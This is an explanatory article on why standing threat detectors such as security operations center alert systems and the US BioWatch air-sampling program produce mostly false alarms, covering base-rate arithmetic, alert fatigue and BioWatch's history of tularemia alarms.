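# False alarms and alert fatigue in standing threat detection systems

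## Why most alarms about rare threats are false

A standing threat detection system watches continuously for an event that rarely or never happens. Examples include BioWatch, a US government program that samples city air for signs of a biological attack, and the systems run by a security operations center (SOC), the team that receives and investigates an organization's computer security alerts. An office that watched for serious incidents involving AI systems would also run one. Most alarms from these systems are false. Poor equipment is part of the reason, but good detectors have the same problem because harmless cases vastly outnumber real threats, so even a very small error rate on harmless cases produces more false alarms than true ones.

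Unlike a single medical test, a standing system runs indefinitely, so it keeps making errors. Its operators can also seldom test it on real threats. Nobody releases anthrax in a subway station to test a sampler, and network defenders can stage only attacks that someone has already thought of. In the late 1990s the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a large test of intrusion detectors, programs that look for break-ins in records of computer activity, on a simulated network. According to the computer security researcher Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them. False alarms did not increase in the same way, and Axelsson suspected a flaw in the test, because the harmless background traffic had probably stayed the same throughout. Operators can therefore learn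 from daily experience how often a standing system raises false alarms, but they have to rely mostly on rehearsals to learn how well it catches threats.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Every case the system examines ends in one of four ways. A hit is a real threat that sets off an alarm, and a miss is one that does not. A false alarm is an alarm without a threat. A correct silence is a case with no threat and no alarm, and nearly every case in a standing system ends this way.

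Whether a detector responds correctly depends partly on its threshold, the strength of evidence at which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. At the lowest setting the detector flags everything and misses nothing, while at the highest it raises no alarms, so none are false. The best setting depends on how much harm missed events and false alarms each cause.

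Four rates describe the result:

- The base rate is the share of all cases examined in which the threat is really present.
- The detection rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real.

People often confuse a low false-alarm rate with high precision. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are real threats, and a detector can do very well on one and very badly on the other. Specialists confuse them too. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found papers that used "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of alarms that were false, and even the share of attacks missed. One survey had compared such figures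 as if they measured the same thing. Axelsson also uses the term inconsistently. His formula divides by harmless events, but the "50%" false alarm rate he thinks operators will not tolerate is a share of alarms.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, ties the four rates together:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

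The top line is the share of all cases that end as hits. The bottom line adds the share that end as false alarms.

Suppose a system examines a million events a day, of which 20 are hostile. It detects 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about 20 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so just under 2% of its alarms are true.

| Hostile events a day | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
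|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 0.1% | 19.8 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.01% | 19.8 | 100 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.01% | 2 | 100 | 1.9% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% barely changes the result. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold helps a good deal, but five in six alarms are still false, and the gain disappears if the threat then becomes ten times rarer. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of a threat before the alarm multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. Here an alarm multiplies the odds by 990, which is strong evidence by most standards, but that only raises them from 1 to 50,000 to about 1 to 50. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly the base rate.

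Common measures of quality can make a detector look good even when most of its alarms are false. The example detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%, because almost all events are harmless. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure for this reason. Test data can also make a detector look better than it is if attacks are too common in it. Erbacher mentions a data set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On data like that, the example detector would have a precision of 99.8%, compared with 2% on the network above.

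### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer security when the field was about twenty years old. The argument has four premises.

1. A small installation, with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, produces about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) a day.
2. It sees one or two attempted intrusions a day, each of which touches about ten records. Two intrusions make 20 hostile records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.
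3. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms and can react to only a few.
4. An officer who finds about half of the alarms false will lose faith in the system.

By Bayes' rule, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection has a precision of 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so this rate produces 100 false alarms a day against two real alarms. The ability to suppress false alarms therefore limits an intrusion detector far more than the ability to recognize attacks.

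Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. With the weaker systems, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would have been real. Some signature detectors, which look for known attack patterns, came close to meeting the requirement, though Axelsson doubted that their results would carry over to live networks.

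The argument's premises are weaker than its arithmetic. Axelsson made up the installation and called its probabilities subjective. The fourth premise, about how security officers respond to false alarms, is the weakest. Nobody had run experiments on this, so Axelsson relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Without that premise, the argument shows that most alarms will be false but not that the system will fail, because one officer might well check a handful of alarms a day even if most were false.

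The share of alarms that are false also depends heavily on the unit that the detector judges. If it gave one verdict per user per day, with two dozen users and two accounts under attack, the base rate would be about 8%, and most alarms would be real even with a false-alarm rate of a few percent. But the alarms would come later and tell the officer only that something was wrong with a user's activity that day. Erbacher's update instead counts single packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. At 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day (a figure from 2011), with 0.37% of packets wrongly flagged and 12 alerts per analyst per hour, an organization would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. No center would hand its analysts raw packets, and Erbacher accepts that grouping traffic into sessions reduces the problem, so the figure is better read as a measure of scale than as a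 staffing estimate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists the low base rate among the main causes of alert fatigue.

### Can a second test rescue precision?

An obvious reply to Axelsson is to retest every alarm. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, works out the effect for medical screening. If the tests err independently, requiring n positive results raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to the nth power. A second test as good as the first would cut the 1,000 daily false alarms in the example to one. Precision would rise from 2% to 95%, while the detection rate would fall only from 99% to 98%.

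Confirming each positive with a second test reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, and weaker tests make this tradeoff worse. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated a rapid COVID-19 test that finds 70% of infections, followed by a laboratory test that finds 90% to confirm each positive. Among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, confirmation cut false positives from 2,400 to 48, but it also cut the infections found from 14,000 to 12,600. When only 50 people in 100,000 carry the virus, as at a border checkpoint, the same error rates imply about 3,000 false positives from the rapid test alone. Confirmation would leave about 60 false positives and 31 or 32 true ones, so about two in three confirmed positives would still be false.

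All of these figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, which is hard to achieve. Balayla warns that repeating the same test under the same conditions may not count as a new observation, and recommends a different test. Even different tests can share errors if their methods are similar. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (2021), a study of veterinary diagnosis, notes that tests based on similar principles tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a harmless bacterium that shares a stretch of DNA with a dangerous one will match that stretch however often a laboratory looks for it. If one in ten of the example's false alarms has a cause that also produces a false positive on the second test, about 100 false alarms remain each day and precision is 16% instead of the 95% calculated under independence.

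*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (2024) points out that repeated results can be compared with the known truth to check whether tests are independent. Operators of a standing system can do this only partly, because they have plenty of false alarms to compare but hardly any real threats. They can therefore learn whether their tests raise false alarms on the same cases long before they learn whether the tests miss the same threats.

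A second test also takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes policies for how long to wait before responding to an intrusion signal. Acting on every signal wastes resources when most are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting may bring more evidence, but it also gives a real intruder more time inside the system.

### What counts as a threat?

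Precision also depends on which alarms operators count as true. An alarm is false when the detector reports something that is not there. It is a benign trigger when the detector correctly finds what it looks for but the cause is harmless. A true alarm that nobody acts on is still a correct detection, because the failure was in the response.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centers. One lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%. The researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers, such as correct reports of an outdated Java version that the organization had chosen to keep. Benign triggers are not always easy to distinguish from false alarms. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm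 even though the rule matched its text correctly. A better detector reduces false alarms, but filtering out benign triggers requires knowledge of the organization that the detector may have no way of getting.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), examined 14.4 million network alerts raised between December 2020 and July 2022 at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of the alerts, failed attempts for 27%, and benign triggers for 49%. The researchers could not classify the remaining 24%. The precision of this set of alerts is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true positives, at least 27% if failed attempts also count, and at least 76% if a rule only has to match what it was written to match.

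Axelsson's base rate of one or two attempts a day is far too low for an open research network, where alerts about blocked attempts alone averaged about 6,800 a day. The center recorded three successful attacks in those months, so the rate is also far too high as a count of successes. One of the three, a break-in through a badly configured database server, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts linked to successful attacks.

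Counting attempts as threats raises precision but does little to help the security officer in Axelsson's argument. Almost 97% of the attempt alerts concerned scans, in which an outsider probes a network for openings, and an automatic system had blocked the source without involving an analyst. The definition of a threat should depend on the response the alarm is meant to prompt. If a person is meant to investigate a possible break-in, only break-ins should count as threats. Attempts still provide some information. About a month before the database break-in, the same attacker had scanned the network on five separate days and set off five alerts.

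### Fatigue, distrust and lack of time

In 2013 a malware detector at the US retailer Target flagged the program thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the company's security operations center in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. An alarm can go unanswered like this for at least three reasons.

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention or response caused by handling many alerts, most of them unimportant. The cry-wolf effect is narrower, and occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to believe or act on the next one. It can affect even a rested person with an empty queue. Some of this distrust is justified, since 98 in 100 alarms from the example detector are false.

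Analysts can miss real threats simply because they don't have time to check every alarm. At Erbacher's pace of 12 alerts an hour, three analysts on eight-hour shifts can check 288 of the example's 1,020 daily alarms. Their response rate, the share of alarms on which they act, is 28% even if they believe every alarm and never lose concentration. If they choose alarms at random, they reach five or six of the 20 real threats on average. More staff would solve this problem, but would not help a team that had stopped trusting its detector.

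*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people lack the time or mental capacity to sort useful alerts from useless ones, and the other is desensitization, in which repetition weakens an alert's effect. In the records of 112 primary care clinicians, each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting a reminder, while the number of patients seen made no difference. If desensitization were the cause, newly introduced reminders should have lost their effect over time, but they did not. This favors overload, though the study cannot rule out distrust because it measured what clinicians clicked, not what they believed.

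Definitions of alert fatigue in computer security tend to combine different causes. Ndichu and colleagues say that it occurs when any one of three measures passes a local limit: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts left without a decision, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Only the fall in accuracy resembles fatigue in the ordinary sense. The false-positive rate mainly reflects the quality of the alerts, and a staff shortage alone can raise the share left undecided.

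Even close observation of behavior may not show whether people dismiss alerts out of fatigue or because they recognize them, and a log of dismissed alerts would look the same in both cases. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described clicking alerts away automatically. Many also felt they could recognize familiar alerts quickly and well from a title or a color, and often did not feel fatigued when they dismissed them.

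## BioWatch's false alarms

From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch produced about one alarm a month across the United States, too few to overload anyone, and none came from an attack. The program therefore shows how a very low base rate affects a detector even without the volume of alerts that security operations centers face.

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, little more than a year after letters containing anthrax killed five people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had air collectors running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the announcement. DHS extended the network to more than 30 areas in 2005.

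### From air filter to alarm

About 600 collectors, most of them outdoors, draw air through filters for up to 24 hours. A worker removes each filter by hand and takes it to a state or local public health laboratory. Collection and delivery can take four hours, and testing can take another eight, so a result arrives 12 to 36 hours after a germ lands on the filter. *Current Quality Assurance (QA) Approach* (Isbell, 2018) gives the airflow as about 100 liters a minute, so a filter takes in about 144 cubic meters of air a day, along with any dust, soil and bacteria in it.

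The sample then goes through five steps:

1. Technicians break open the cells caught on the filter and extract their DNA.
2. They screen the DNA with one test for each of five listed agents. A busy laboratory may pool material from two or three filters at this stage.
3. If a screening test is positive, they verify the result on each filter separately, with at least three tests that look for different stretches of that agent's DNA. For most agents, three tests must be positive.
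4. If verification is positive too, the laboratory's director or a deputy declares a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR).
5. A local committee of health officials, emergency responders and others decides, in consultation with federal agencies, whether the BAR signals a danger and what to do about it.

DHS counts BARs by collector, so one cloud of bacteria that reaches three collectors can produce three BARs. The committee's decision also draws on evidence from outside the laboratory. Toby Merlin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told a 2013 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns Over BioWatch and the Surveillance of Bioterrorism* (2014), that CDC may ask local officials to retest the sample or collect new samples near the collector. He said CDC also asks intelligence agencies about possible threats and specialists what else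 could have caused the result.

### The cycle cutoff

All of the DNA tests use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. In each cycle, heat splits the double-stranded DNA into single strands, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each one. Each cycle can therefore double the amount, so thirty cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. If the chosen stretch is absent, there should be nothing to copy.

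The less target DNA there is on a filter, the more cycles the test needs to produce a signal. The cycle cutoff is the point after which a signal no longer counts as positive. When Isbell described the system in 2017, any signal before cycle 40 counted as positive in the screening tests.

The cutoff is a threshold in the sense used earlier, except that a higher cutoff accepts weaker evidence. Each extra cycle roughly halves the amount of DNA needed for a positive result, so raising the cutoff from 35 to 40 would let a test detect about 1/32 as much DNA. It would also produce more false positives because, as GAO explains, PCR sometimes copies DNA that does not belong to the target, and extra cycles let those copies build up.

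A stricter cutoff removes faint signals, but it does little to prevent false alarms from harmless bacteria that contain the exact DNA sequence a test targets. If enough of these bacteria land on the filter, the signal will appear early and pass even a strict cutoff.

### 149 alarms and no attacks

GAO counted 149 BARs from 2003 through 2014 and reported that none was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from the tests for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, and the rest from the tests for *Brucella*, which mainly affects cattle. The tests for anthrax and the other listed agents produced no BARs.

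Six hundred collectors, read once a day for twelve years, would produce about 2.6 million filter-days. The true figure is somewhat lower because the network was smaller before 2005. Based on 2.6 million filter-days, BioWatch produced one BAR per 17,600 filter-days, a false-alarm rate of just under 0.006%. At that rate, a city with 20 collectors would get a BAR roughly every two and a half years.

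The precision of these alarms was nevertheless zero. Even a better test would have had zero precision unless it raised no false alarms at all, because there was no attack to detect. Zero precision therefore reveals little about the quality of the tests. An official who receives the next BAR must still judge how likely it is to be real. At the average rate of about 12 a year, BioWatch would raise some 1,200 false alarms in a century. If one detectable attack occurred in that time and set off one BAR, the odds that any given BAR was real would be about 1 to 1,200 before anyone looked at other evidence. With one attack a decade, the odds would be about 1 to 120.

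DHS's figures imply a lower false-alarm rate. In July 2012 its chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, wrote that BioWatch had detected naturally occurring pathogens 37 times in 7 million tests, or about once per 190,000 tests, according to CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012). The 7 million probably counts individual DNA tests, several for each filter, because 600 collectors could have produced only about 2 million daily filters by then. The count of 37 is harder to explain, since GAO lists 144 BARs by the end of 2011. Dividing DHS's test total by GAO's count gives about one BAR per 49,000 tests. The choice of figures doesn't affect precision, because neither DHS nor GAO reports a real attack among the detections.

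Press counts also differ. The Los Angeles Times article *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) reports 56 documented false alarms through 2008, a period for which GAO lists 87 BARs. The newspaper may have counted episodes where GAO counted collectors, but it also defined false alarms more broadly. It included a positive anthrax result from the 2008 Super Bowl in Arizona. That result cannot have been a BAR if, as GAO found, the anthrax tests never produced one.

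### Harmless relatives

GAO reports that the *Francisella* BARs have been attributed to a relative of the tularemia bacterium that lives in the environment and does not cause disease. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were. The Pentagon had set up a group of scientists to measure how often certain germs appear in nature, but, according to the Los Angeles Times, officials disbanded it in the rush to deploy BioWatch.

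Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helped develop BioWatch, recognized the problem early. The Los Angeles Times' *Early warnings on BioWatch* (2012) describes five patent applications the laboratory filed between 2003 and 2006, three of them for better ways to tell the tularemia bacterium from its relatives. In an application from December 2006, the laboratory complained of a "higher than acceptable rate" of false positives. DHS would not say whether BioWatch had adopted any of the patented methods.

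The verification step does not reliably solve the problem, because a close relative may have inherited all three stretches of DNA that the tests look for. Until late 2011, BioWatch also got its tests for both screening and verification from CDC, which made the two steps more likely to produce the same errors.

During the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, an air sample from a prototype of the system at the airport tested positive for anthrax. Utah's governor at the time, Mike Leavitt, told the Los Angeles Times that technicians had retested it four times and got a positive result each time. A final round of tests that evening was negative, and nobody has identified the cause of the positive results.

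Routine quality checks are also poorly suited to finding look-alikes. Isbell explains that laboratories analyze test samples alongside the real ones every day. Some contain added target material and others are blanks, and the program's benchmark for false positives is 2%. If 2% of 600 daily filters led to a BAR, there would be 12 false alarms a day, but the system produced about 12 a year. The benchmark is therefore far too loose to show whether the false-alarm rate in the field is acceptable. The blanks also come from old filters that a laboratory has already found free of the agents. A filter with enough of a look-alike to cause a positive result would usually fail that check and never become a blank. The quality checks can catch contamination and careless work, but the program has to learn about look-alikes from real air samples.

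### Houston and Denver

The first positive result came from Houston, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny*. Over three days in October 2003, three collectors there picked up DNA that matched the tularemia bacterium. The region's hospitals had reported no cases. Mary desVignes-Kendrick, the city's health director, told the Los Angeles Times that she wanted to question hospital officials closely, in case doctors had missed early symptoms or mistaken them for flu. DHS officials told her not to reveal to doctors and nurses what she was looking for. After a week it was clear there had been no attack.

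Early in 2004, just before Houston hosted the Super Bowl, a sample taken two blocks from the stadium tested positive for tularemia. Officials checked with hospitals again, dismissed the result, and the game went ahead. Three weeks later Charles McQueary, a DHS undersecretary, told a House subcommittee that BioWatch had taken more than half a million samples and had "yet to have our first false alarm." McQueary later explained that he had believed the tularemia bacterium was present in Houston, though not because of an attack. Nobody has determined whether it was, but researchers later found harmless relatives of the bacterium in the area.

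The Denver alarm came on August 28, 2008, the last day of the Democratic National Convention. Barack Obama was due to accept the presidential nomination that night before 80,000 people. Shortly before 9 a.m., Chris Lindley, an epidemiologist at Colorado's health department, learned that a sample from the convention site had tested positive for tularemia. Lindley's team set up a conference call with scores of officials, including some from DHS, the Secret Service and the White House.

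The Colorado officials had several reasons to doubt the result. It came from a single collector, which the Secret Service had placed on the grounds of the convention arena, and none of the state's own collectors had given a positive result. Hospitals had seen no unusual infections. Lindley and Ned Calonge, the state's chief medical officer, also said they would not have put the collector where people and vehicles could stir up dust. A tree 12 yards away had attracted squirrels, which can carry tularemia.

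A federal team was ready to take more samples, but its members would have had to wear conspicuous protective suits beside a row of television trucks. State workers went instead, without the protective suits, and collected soil, water and other material. Tests found no pathogen, and at 3 p.m. Lindley told the other agencies that Colorado was closing the matter. Obama spoke on schedule, and nobody fell ill with tularemia. The negative results made an attack seem less likely but did not show what had been on the filter. It could have been the tularemia bacterium from an animal or a harmless related bacterium in the dust.

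### The dispute over "false positive"

DHS officials have maintained that these results were not errors. The Los Angeles Times quotes Garza as saying in 2012 that "there has never been a false positive result." In a blog post that CIDRAP News describes, Garza compared BioWatch to a home smoke detector, which goes off for burnt toast as well as for a serious fire. Michael Walter, who managed the program, testified to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in 2013 that a BAR "simply means that DNA of a select organism is present" and that officials need more information to tell whether an attack has occurred.

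CDC officials called the BARs false positives, and GAO used the same term when describing DHS's efforts to reduce them. A National Academy of Sciences panel also rejected DHS's interpretation and wrote of "BAR false positives." Scientific American said the detections were technically correct but amounted to false alarms, because they pointed to a possible attack when there had been none.

The dispute is partly about facts, because a BAR without an attack can have three quite different causes:

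- **Laboratory error.** The sample was contaminated or the test malfunctioned, and the air contained no matching DNA.
- **A harmless relative.** Matching DNA was in the air, but it came from a different organism.
- **A natural source.** The listed bacterium itself was in the air, from soil, water or an animal.

Garza's comparison to burnt toast fits cases where the target organism came from a natural source, since burnt toast gives off real smoke. These are the benign triggers described earlier. Detecting a harmless relative is more like shower steam setting off the smoke detector, because the test has mistaken the relative for the target. Such a detection is a false alarm even by Walter's definition, since the relative is not one of the "select" organisms. If most BARs came from relatives, as GAO reports, DHS's argument covers only a minority of them.

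Each definition of a false positive has a use. It makes sense to judge a laboratory by whether matching DNA was on the filter, since technicians cannot control what blows past a collector. Test designers need to know whether the DNA came from the listed bacterium or a relative, because testing a different stretch of DNA can rule out a relative. Even a perfect test for the tularemia bacterium, however, will detect it when it came from a squirrel. Officials deciding whether to close a stadium need to know how often a BAR has meant an attack. McQueary and Garza gave Congress and the public an answer suited to judging laboratories, which made the alarms sound far more reliable as warnings of an attack than they were.

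### Did new tests stop the false alarms?

The yearly numbers come from GAO, which also describes the changes to the tests.

| Year | BARs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 | |
| 2004 | 19 | |
| 2005 | 4 | Network expands to more than 30 areas |
| 2006 | 9 | |
| 2007 | 31 | |
| 2008 | 16 | *Brucella* tests end (March) |
| 2009 | 20 | |
| 2010 | 23 | |
| 2011 | 14 | Stricter cycle cutoff (August); new screening tests begin (November) |
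| 2012 | 5 | Switch to new screening tests complete; new *Francisella* tests (December) |
| 2013 | 0 | |
| 2014 | 0 | |

BioWatch stopped testing for *Brucella* because CDC had moved it to a lower threat category, not to reduce false alarms. That ended BARs for *Brucella*, but the total number of BARs still rose in each of the next two years.

The later changes did aim to reduce false positives. The stricter cutoff excluded some weak signals. The new screening tests, from the Department of Defense, targeted different stretches of DNA from the CDC tests, which BioWatch kept for verification. A look-alike now had to match both sets of tests to cause a false positive. The last change addressed the main cause with tests designed to tell disease-causing *Francisella* from harmless species. There were no BARs from then through the end of 2014.

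GAO said the fall was consistent with the changes having worked, but did not conclude that they had caused it. The number of BARs had varied widely in earlier years without explanation, from 4 in 2005 to 31 in 2007, and GAO had not analyzed the cause itself.

A rough calculation suggests that luck alone is unlikely to explain the two years without BARs. If BARs occurred independently at four a year, the rate in the quietest early year, the chance of two years without any would be about 1 in 3,000. But BARs can come in clusters, as they did in Houston. If the same four a year arrived in groups of three, the chance would rise to about 1 in 14. The average rate before 2011 was about 16 a year, which would make two years without any much less likely, even with clustering. The new tests are therefore the most plausible explanation, but DHS made all three changes within a year and a half, so yearly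 totals cannot show which of them mattered.

Alarms can also fall because a system has become worse at detecting the threat. GAO notes that a stricter cutoff generally makes a PCR test less likely to detect an agent that is present. Requiring several positive tests has a similar effect. If one screening test and three verification tests each missed 5% of contaminated samples, and their misses were independent, the full sequence would miss about 19%. In practice the misses would probably overlap, so the full sequence would miss fewer. Seth Foldy, a physician who served on the National Academies panel that reviewed BioWatch, told Scientific American that making the system less sensitive was not necessarily the right way to avoid false positives.

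The program also had problems with its checks for missed detections. Isbell reports that until 2015 the program prepared test samples with killed agents, which became unavailable after a recall. The first replacement, a set of DNA constructs, led to too many missed detections in 2016. The program blamed the form of the constructs used to check the Defense Department tests and changed the material in 2017.

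GAO cites a National Academies finding that false positives in a system of this kind have no permanent solution, because bacteria keep evolving and new relatives of the listed agents appear. The National Academies recommended that BioWatch keep checking its tests against an updated collection of these relatives. No yearly count of BARs after 2014 appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the false alarms have returned.

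## Whether BioWatch's alarms could be acted on

A correct BioWatch alarm reduces harm only if it leads someone to act sooner. Without BioWatch, officials would learn of an attack when patients reached doctors, so the alarm's value depends on what officials do before then. If they wait for the first patients anyway, a real alarm has little value. Acting on a false alarm does harm, because the response costs money, disrupts a city and may lead people to take drugs they don't need.

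### From release to treatment

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, evaluated BioWatch at DHS's request. Its report, *BioWatch and Enhanced National Biosurveillance Resources* (2011), lists ten things that must happen before BioWatch can reduce illness and death. The committee rated only one as likely, that the laboratory gets a positive result when the germ is on the filter, and it put a question mark after that rating. The others were uncertain, or depended on the germ, the weather or the city. DHS had not given the committee its estimates of how likely an attack was, or how likely an attacker was to strike a BioWatch city in a way that the system could detect.

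If an attacker releases one of the listed agents in a BioWatch city, four links have to hold. The probabilities in this table are assumed only for illustration, and each is conditional on the links above it holding.

| Link | Assumed probability | Overall chance if this link alone became certain |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud reaches a collector | 50% | 12% |
| The tests detect the agent | 80% | 7.5% |
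| Officials believe the alarm and act before patients appear | 30% | 20% |
| Medicine arrives in time | 50% | 12% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 6% chance that the alarm leads to earlier treatment. A perfect laboratory test would raise that only to 7.5%, while officials who always acted at once would raise it to 20%. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for any others. Raising a probability that is already high adds little, and if one is near zero, the overall chance stays near zero however high the others are.

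The product is too pessimistic for a very large attack. A cloud that covered half a city would reach several collectors and leave strong signals on their filters, making officials more likely to believe the result. Treatment can also partly succeed, since drugs that reach some people late may still reach others in time.

### Reaching a collector

BioWatch has few collectors for the area it covers, so their placement matters a great deal. DHS used computer models of how a cloud spreads through a city to help place them, and the National Academies warned that these models are sensitive to their assumptions. In its 2015 audit, GAO added that the siting work considered only one of the five listed agents. This is a serious limitation because infectious doses differ widely. According to the Los Angeles Times, as few as 10 to 50 inhaled particles of the tularemia bacterium can cause disease, compared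 with 8,000 to 50,000 anthrax spores. A tularemia cloud could therefore make many people ill at concentrations too low for anthrax to do much harm.

*Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), a report by the department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), criticized the program for operating in only 22 of the 50 states, although its mission statement promised a nationwide system. The number of states may even overstate coverage, because DHS itself says BioWatch protects roughly one-third of the population. However, an attacker who wanted mass casualties would probably choose a large city, which is where BioWatch operates.

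The inspector general also found that BioWatch tested for only 6 of the 14 agents that a 2017 DHS assessment identified as threats. (GAO counts five because it treats two closely related agents as one.) If an attacker used one of the other eight, the chance of a useful alarm would be close to zero even if everything else worked well.

The inspector general also found that 34 of the 35 local BioWatch jurisdictions sometimes failed to collect air samples in 2018 and 2019. This is less serious than it sounds. The auditors counted 906 samples lost when collectors had no power, sometimes because someone had unplugged them, and 13 lost to vandalism, tampering or theft. 600 collectors would have produced about 387,000 daily samples in the period the data cover, so roughly 1 sample in 430 was lost to power failures. The lack of physical security is more worrying, because an attacker could unplug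 a collector on purpose. Auditors visited 17 sites and found 6 without barriers or locks.

### An unproven claim about large attacks

DHS officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect catastrophic attacks, which they defined as attacks that make at least 10,000 people ill. GAO found that they had no sound basis for this claim. In the twelve years since BioWatch began, DHS had never set performance requirements for it. To set them, it would have had to work out how thin the cloud from an attack of that size might be when it reached a collector, and then how reliably the system must detect it. Without those figures, DHS could measure the lowest concentration the system detects but could not tell whether that was low enough.

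GAO reviewed four main tests of the system and its parts, none of which closely resembled a real attack. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site, ran the only test of the whole process, from air collector to laboratory result, in a closed chamber with killed versions of four of the five agents. The test did not include the dust and pollutants that can interfere with detection in a city, or examine whether a sample decays during a day on the filter. A Navy laboratory released a harmless stand-in for one agent outdoors, and the system detected it. But the laboratory did not vary the concentration systematically, so the demonstration could not establish how small a release the system would miss.

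Officials cited computer simulations as evidence of how well BioWatch could detect an attack. The main set, from Sandia National Laboratories, compared hypothetical detection systems in which every collector was in the best possible place. The simulations that DHS used to choose real sites relied on a 2004 test that predated several changes to the system. They also produced a score called the fraction of population protected, which gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. GAO objected that this score does not measure how often the system would detect an attack with 10,000 casualties. None of the simulations combined recent test results with the real collector sites and a full account of the uncertainties.

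None of this shows that BioWatch would miss a large attack. Its alarms are even some evidence that it works, because collectors repeatedly caught bacterial DNA in city air and laboratories found it. The National Academies based its "likely" rating on these detections. But these involved only two of the listed agents or their relatives, and nobody knows how much of the same material the system missed.

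In *Biosurveillance* (2015), GAO recommended that DHS stop pursuing upgrades until it had set requirements, measured the existing system against them and accounted for the uncertainties. The follow-up notes published online with the report list this recommendation as closed and not implemented, although DHS had sponsored further workshops and laboratory assessments.

### Why officials wait for more evidence

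In 2011, CDC scientists told White House aides that they would not release emergency drugs based on a BioWatch alert alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system*. After every alarm so far, local health authorities had decided, sometimes with great trepidation, not to treat it as an attack.

The National Academies' full report, *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), called the term "BioWatch Actionable Result" (BAR) misleading because a BAR alone would seldom justify action. A BAR doesn't show that any germs were alive or that anyone had breathed them in. Some health officials told the committee they would hesitate to hand out drugs across a city without a confirmed case of disease in a person or an animal.

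Even officials who trusted the laboratory completely would want more evidence before dispensing drugs, so their caution need not come from lost trust. Under the earlier assumption of one attack a century, there would be some 1,200 false BARs for each real one, and officials who dispensed drugs after every BAR would nearly always do so needlessly. Antibiotics and vaccines also harm a few of the people who take them.

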